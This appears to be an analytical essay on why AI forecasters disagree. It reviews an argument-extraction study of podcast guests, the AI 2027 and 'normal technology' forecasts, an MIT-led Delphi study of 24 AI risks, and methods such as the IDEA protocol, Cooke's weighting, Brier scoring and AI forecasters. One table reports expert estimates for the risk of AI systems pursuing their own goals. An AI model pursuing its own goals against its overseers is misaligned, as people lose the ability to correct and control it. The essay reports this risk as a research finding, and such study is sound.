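Another study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first circulated in December 2025), examined the reasons people give for their views. It analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models broke the guests' arguments about AI into premises, and a third combined the results. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

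The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. In arguments about extinction, 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. In arguments about jobs, 48% were about forecasts, 38% were about cause and effect and only 7% were about values.

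A given pair of forecasters may not fit this pattern. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about the causal questions of whether the gains would spread and whether the job market would correct itself. They also disagreed about values, specifically how much a society owes people who lose from a change that benefits the average person.

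Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where a third of all disagreements were about values. One guest might point out that a chatbot makes users less lonely, and another might accept this but deny that the chatbot offers real companionship. There were so few of these arguments that the difference could be due to chance.

The results agree with the adversarial collaboration, which also traced most of the disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes. But speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Guests on a technology podcast may also talk more about mechanisms than senators or bishops would. Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced the speakers themselves.

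### Ideology or a summary of the evidence?

The two camps are hard to place on the left-right scale. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger social safety net and suggest taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts, ideas usually associated with the left. They also warn against government restrictions on companies and excessive bureaucracy, as many conservatives do. Larsen's former organisation advised politicians of both parties. The camps differ more clearly on whether control of AI should be central or dispersed, and on that question their policy preferences resemble an ideology.

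Critics of both texts argue that the forecasts follow from a prior worldview. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to people wanting it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related danger, writing that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and predictions "reinforce each other".

Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that people may have adopted generative AI more slowly than personal computers, even though some 40% of US adults had used it within two years of its arrival on the mass market and computers took three years to reach 20%. They point out that a computer cost far more and that people used AI for few hours. This is a fair point, but they then count slow adoption as support for their assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. Kokotajlo's group runs a similar risk with benchmarks. Its members treat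 some tests of AI's research skills as important evidence that automated research is near, and someone who already expects that will find the tests more convincing.

A worldview can summarize a great deal of evidence, much like a prior in Bayes' rule. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, and say they would depart from it if they saw specific evidence that AI was different. They have also written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen pushed their median forecasts back by two to four years within seven months, even though the title of their best-known work, "AI 2027", made the change embarrassing.

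Both groups have responded to evidence, which counts against the idea that they simply forecast what they want. But Kokotajlo's group changed its dates and kept its account of how AI will take off, while Narayanan and Kapoor changed their research priorities and kept their account of why society will adapt slowly. Both groups' beliefs about causes have changed much less than their other views, as one would expect if those beliefs act as priors.

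### Claims that can already be checked

Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive about a year late. The group also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. This was a more serious miss than the general delay because everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on that acceleration, though the estimate covers a period before the much stronger models of late 2026.

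In the joint essay, both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That forecast was too cautious, at least in mathematics. In December 2026, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*.

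But when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions about AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A computer can check a proof, but there is no similar test for whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these two kinds of task. If the gap lasts, it would help explain how AI could solve famous problems and still fail to take over AI research.

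The joint essay's forecast about benchmarks is on course, but one benchmark on its list, the programming test SWE-bench, shows why the groups disagree about what benchmarks measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the main version was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence of skill at real programming.

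Some claims are too vague to score. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but there is no agreed list of tasks or acceptable failure rate, so each side can judge the result for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They set no date, so no result could confirm the prediction, though a strong AI forecaster could refute it.

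Kapoor and Narayanan cite the low unemployment of 2026 in support of their view, but it is weak evidence against the view of Kokotajlo's group, which also expects most people to keep working until strong AGI is close. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would be more informative, because the two groups expect different results well before strong AGI.

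## Delphi studies and other structured ways of collecting judgments

The joint essay on "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" came out of a negotiation between named writers who had donors and readers to think about. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Delphi is a form of structured elicitation, the collection of expert judgments under fixed rules for wording, feedback and aggregation.

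### How Delphi works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described three features of the method: anonymous answers, several rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary, such as the median, as the group's final answer. He wanted to avoid three problems with meetings: the person who talks most has the most influence but often isn't the best informed, much of the talk has little to do with the question, and people feel pressure to agree.

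In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues tested the Delphi method on students in Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a later finding by Rowe, Wright and McColl that people's accuracy improved more when they saw either statistics or arguments from the group than when they saw neither. But Dalkey's students were answering almanac questions, whose answers were already known.

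### The MIT-led study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks, including fraud, job losses, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The core team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

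Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario without new safeguards, and again for a scenario in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

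Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other people's anonymous comments and a summary of them. The form already contained their earlier answers, so anyone who did nothing kept them. The team then averaged the experts' percentages.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
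| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It stayed above 10% for five of them even with pragmatic measures, and it never fell below 5%.

An average can be above 10% even if most experts are far below it. If eight experts say 2% and two say 60%, the average is 13.6% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and they applied their test for consensus only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The study's website, MIT's *Delphi findings*, labels the results as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", so readers could wrongly take 21.5% to mean that about a fifth of the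 experts expect a catastrophe.

The 18 risks also overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The team didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and readers can't calculate it from the separate figures.

### What counted as a catastrophe

An outcome could qualify as catastrophic in any of ten areas. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

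Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. On that scale, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. That threshold is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

Some experts thought AI had already passed the threshold for catastrophe or easily could. One argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, a figure apparently reached by spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. Another noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole gained. The same confusion between gross and net losses affects job forecasts. Two experts with identical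 expectations could therefore answer 95% and 1% because one was thinking of scams and the other of mass death.

In a pilot test, the financial threshold was $10 billion. The team raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year, but they did not raise the upper limit of the level below, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The baseline for measuring harm was also unclear. One expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. A reader of Slattery's (2026) *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by one of the study's leaders, wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not only AI. If they hardly changed, the reader suggested, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

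The study's broad definition probably explains much of the gap between its results and those of forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The study's own figures are useful for ranking risks but are a poor guide to the chance of mass death.

Publicity for the study made its findings sound more alarming. MIT's Sloan business school announced that catastrophic risks from AI were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper supports a similar claim partly with guidelines for dam safety. Those guidelines are mainly about deaths, so they aren't comparable with a probability that also includes scams and lost wages.

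### Who was on the panel

Of the 272 experts, 227 reported what kind of organisation they worked for.

| Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 44.9% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Other company | 30 | 13.2% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4.0% |

Anonymity and feedback can't make up for the absence of people who were left off the panel. Suppose the nine panelists from frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI, put a risk at 5% and everyone else put it at 20%. The average would be 19.4%, but it would be 12.5% if half the panel worked at such companies. In reality, company staff could also give higher estimates than others, since Anthropic's staff expected higher unemployment than the public did.

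Recruitment may have favoured people who worry about AI. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or governance, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. People who think the risks are exaggerated have less reason to make a career of studying them. Some participants also nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than other experts.

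The panel's make-up matters even more for the ratings of responsibility, because these depend on values. The experts gave most of the responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. One expert disagreed about job losses, arguing that makers of solar panels aren't responsible for coal miners' lost jobs. More evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement. A panel with many company employees might have accepted the same facts and still reached a different consensus.

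Saeri and colleagues did not compare answers by employer, so it is unknown whether people at AI companies rated the risks differently. They also did not report how far answers moved between rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether three rounds achieved more than one survey would have. Their published data may allow other researchers to find out.

One expert raised the vulnerability rating for schools from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's comments, explaining that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team chose which written comments to publish partly for their clear and concrete reasoning, so the published comments are unlikely to include any from people who changed an answer just to fit in.

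### Learning or conformity

When a panel's answers converge, its members may have learned from each other or felt uncomfortable disagreeing. Anonymity reduces that discomfort, but Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi. They also warned that a panel member's confidence may be a sign of status rather than expertise.

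Dalkey's experiments suggest a way to tell learning from conformity when the true answer is known. Suppose the answer is 120 and the group's median guess is 100. Eva guesses 140 and Finn guesses 60, so both are 40 away from the median, but Finn is 60 away from the truth and Eva is only 20 away. If they only want to fit in, they should change their guesses by the same amount. If Finn moves more, knowledge probably plays a part too. Dalkey found that the size of students' changes depended on their distance from both the median and the true answer, which suggests that both the group and the truth influenced them.

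In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call an opinion change "virtuous" if it brings someone closer to the right answer. In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how often people changed their minds but not how much their forecasts improved. Large changes of opinion between rounds of a Delphi study therefore don't prove that its forecasts have improved.

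Nobody can yet measure virtuous change, meaning movement toward the right answer, in forecasts for 2030. Organisers could measure it on added questions that will be resolved within months. They could also show a random half of the panel only the group's numbers and the other half only its arguments. If both halves moved equally far, the content of the arguments probably wasn't the main reason. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, showed that such experiments are possible in a real Delphi study by randomly choosing which experts would see their own earlier ratings. They also developed two measures of conformity.

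Even an experiment like this can't fully separate the two explanations. A person who moves towards the median without seeing any arguments may be conforming, or may reasonably think that a hundred informed people are unlikely to be badly wrong. That reasoning is weaker if the hundred people have similar jobs and read the same papers. As Bolger and colleagues point out, averaging cancels random errors but keeps any bias the whole group shares.

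### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is meant to reduce misunderstandings and the pressure to agree. Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed it during a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s.

Participants first research a question and answer it privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes before the best guess should make people less overconfident. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for reasons and clears up ambiguous wording. Finally, they answer again in private, without having to reach agreement, and the organisers average the results.

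Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the second answers, given after discussion, were more accurate than the first. Some of that improvement could come from thinking about a question twice, so the study is better evidence for the whole procedure than for discussion alone.

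A discussion of this kind would have helped the MIT-led study, because a facilitator could have found out early that some people were counting scams while others were thinking of a million deaths. The protocol would do less for disputes like the one in the adversarial collaboration on extinction, where misunderstanding was not the main problem.

### Cooke's method

In most Delphi studies, every expert's answer counts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. It targets overconfidence and keeps organisers from relying on reputation.

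The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The truth should therefore fall outside the range between the lowest and highest values about one time in ten.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions, and the truth falls outside the first expert's range once and outside the second's five times. An expert whose ranges were as reliable as they should be would miss five or more times in only about one of every 600 ten-question tests. The second expert is almost certainly overconfident and would get a weight close to zero. Cooke's full calculation also checks the experts' middle values. It rewards narrow ranges too, because otherwise an expert could pass by giving very wide ones.

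Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from most of the test questions and tried them on the rest. On a score that combines reliability with precision, the weighted forecasts beat simple averages in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from precision, since the weighted ranges were much narrower but somewhat less reliable. Cooke has an interest in the method's success, but this result would be very unlikely by chance.

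The method could reduce political bias if the test questions exposed it. Organisers could include some questions whose answers would disappoint the left and some whose answers would disappoint the right. Experts whose errors mainly favoured one side would then be given less weight, and no one would have to prove their motives.

Good test questions are hard to find for long-range AI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on extinction, so weighting forecasters by that accuracy would have changed the group's forecast very little.

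### Scoring rules

Scoring rules are meant to discourage deliberate exaggeration and careless guessing by giving honest forecasts the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better.

Suppose a union economist privately gives a 20% chance that US unemployment will pass 8% by the end of 2028, but considers publishing 50% to get more attention.

| Published forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score, given a belief of 20% |
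|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

By the economist's own beliefs, exaggerating makes the expected score worse by 0.09. The general formula shows why.

*expected score = belief × (1 − belief) + (published forecast − belief)²*

The first part comes from real uncertainty, and the forecaster can't reduce it. The second part is zero only if the published forecast equals the belief. The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the economist's best choice would be to publish 0%, which has an expected penalty of 0.2, compared with 0.32 for an honest 20%.

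There is fairly good evidence that rewarding accuracy reduces political bias. Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Apparently, some people who gave partisan answers without payment knew better or were less sure than they sounded. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

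But a score influences only people who care about it. The economist may accept a loss of 0.09 points if a frightening number brings the union new members. The Brier score also does little to discourage exaggeration about very unlikely events. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% and publishes 1% has exaggerated tenfold, but expects to lose only 0.00008 points.

Prizes for accuracy give forecasters almost no incentive on questions about 2100. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and at an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 now. A forecaster who cared only about prize money should also publish a 0% chance of extinction whatever they believed, since they can be paid only if humanity survives. For its long-range questions, the tournament on existential risk therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

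### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have no careers or donors to protect, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. The best AI forecasters are specialised systems from start-ups, and ordinary language models are about six months behind them.

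ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Harford reports a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A score of 68.9 equals a Brier score of about 0.097. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. This makes the 0.1-point gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems meaningless, but those systems' lead over ordinary people is much larger, at 6 points.

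Many of the forecasts that matter most in debates about AI are conditional, such as how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on standard ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the format. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test. Until the results are available, an AI system's good record on standard questions is weak evidence that it can answer conditional ones well.

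Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer a question about policy. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helped them win, rather than because their policies did damage. An AI system could try to allow for this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has shown how well that works. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

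AI forecasters have also done badly at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, but AI solved one. Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", has a stake in the view that forecasters underestimate AI, but Todd's comparison of earlier forecasts with actual progress found the same pattern.

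Language models may have political leanings too. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a government minister or central banker and rate economic policies from 0 to 100. Each description listed the policy's expected effects on seven outcomes, which Chupilkin varied systematically to produce 64,000 ratings. Higher unemployment lowered the rating by about 16 points, and greater inequality or environmental harm by about 14 each. Higher public debt lowered it by nine points and higher inflation by seven, while faster growth raised it by only three. Unemployment also had the largest effect on the ratings that four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave a government spending plan.

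Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre orientation. The label is reasonable, but the exact ranking depends on the size of the change Chupilkin chose for each outcome. These models are also much older than the ones that now match superforecasters.

The experiment measured the models' preferences, not their predictions, because Chupilkin gave them each policy's effects in advance. A model could rate unemployment as worse than inflation and still forecast both accurately. But such a preference could influence forecasts where evidence is thin, as it may with human economists. If models from different companies share the same preference, averaging their forecasts won't remove its influence.

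A leaning in an AI model could also influence human forecasters. In the MIT-led study, participants saw AI-generated summaries of other experts' comments before they revised their answers. They could also read the full comments, but a summary that gave more space to one side could have shifted the whole panel's answers.

Researchers could test AI forecasters for political bias more directly by asking them twice to forecast the effects of the same tax cut, changing only the party that proposes it, and comparing the probabilities. For questions that close within a year or two, they could also check whether the errors favour one party, as Kay and colleagues did with professional economists.
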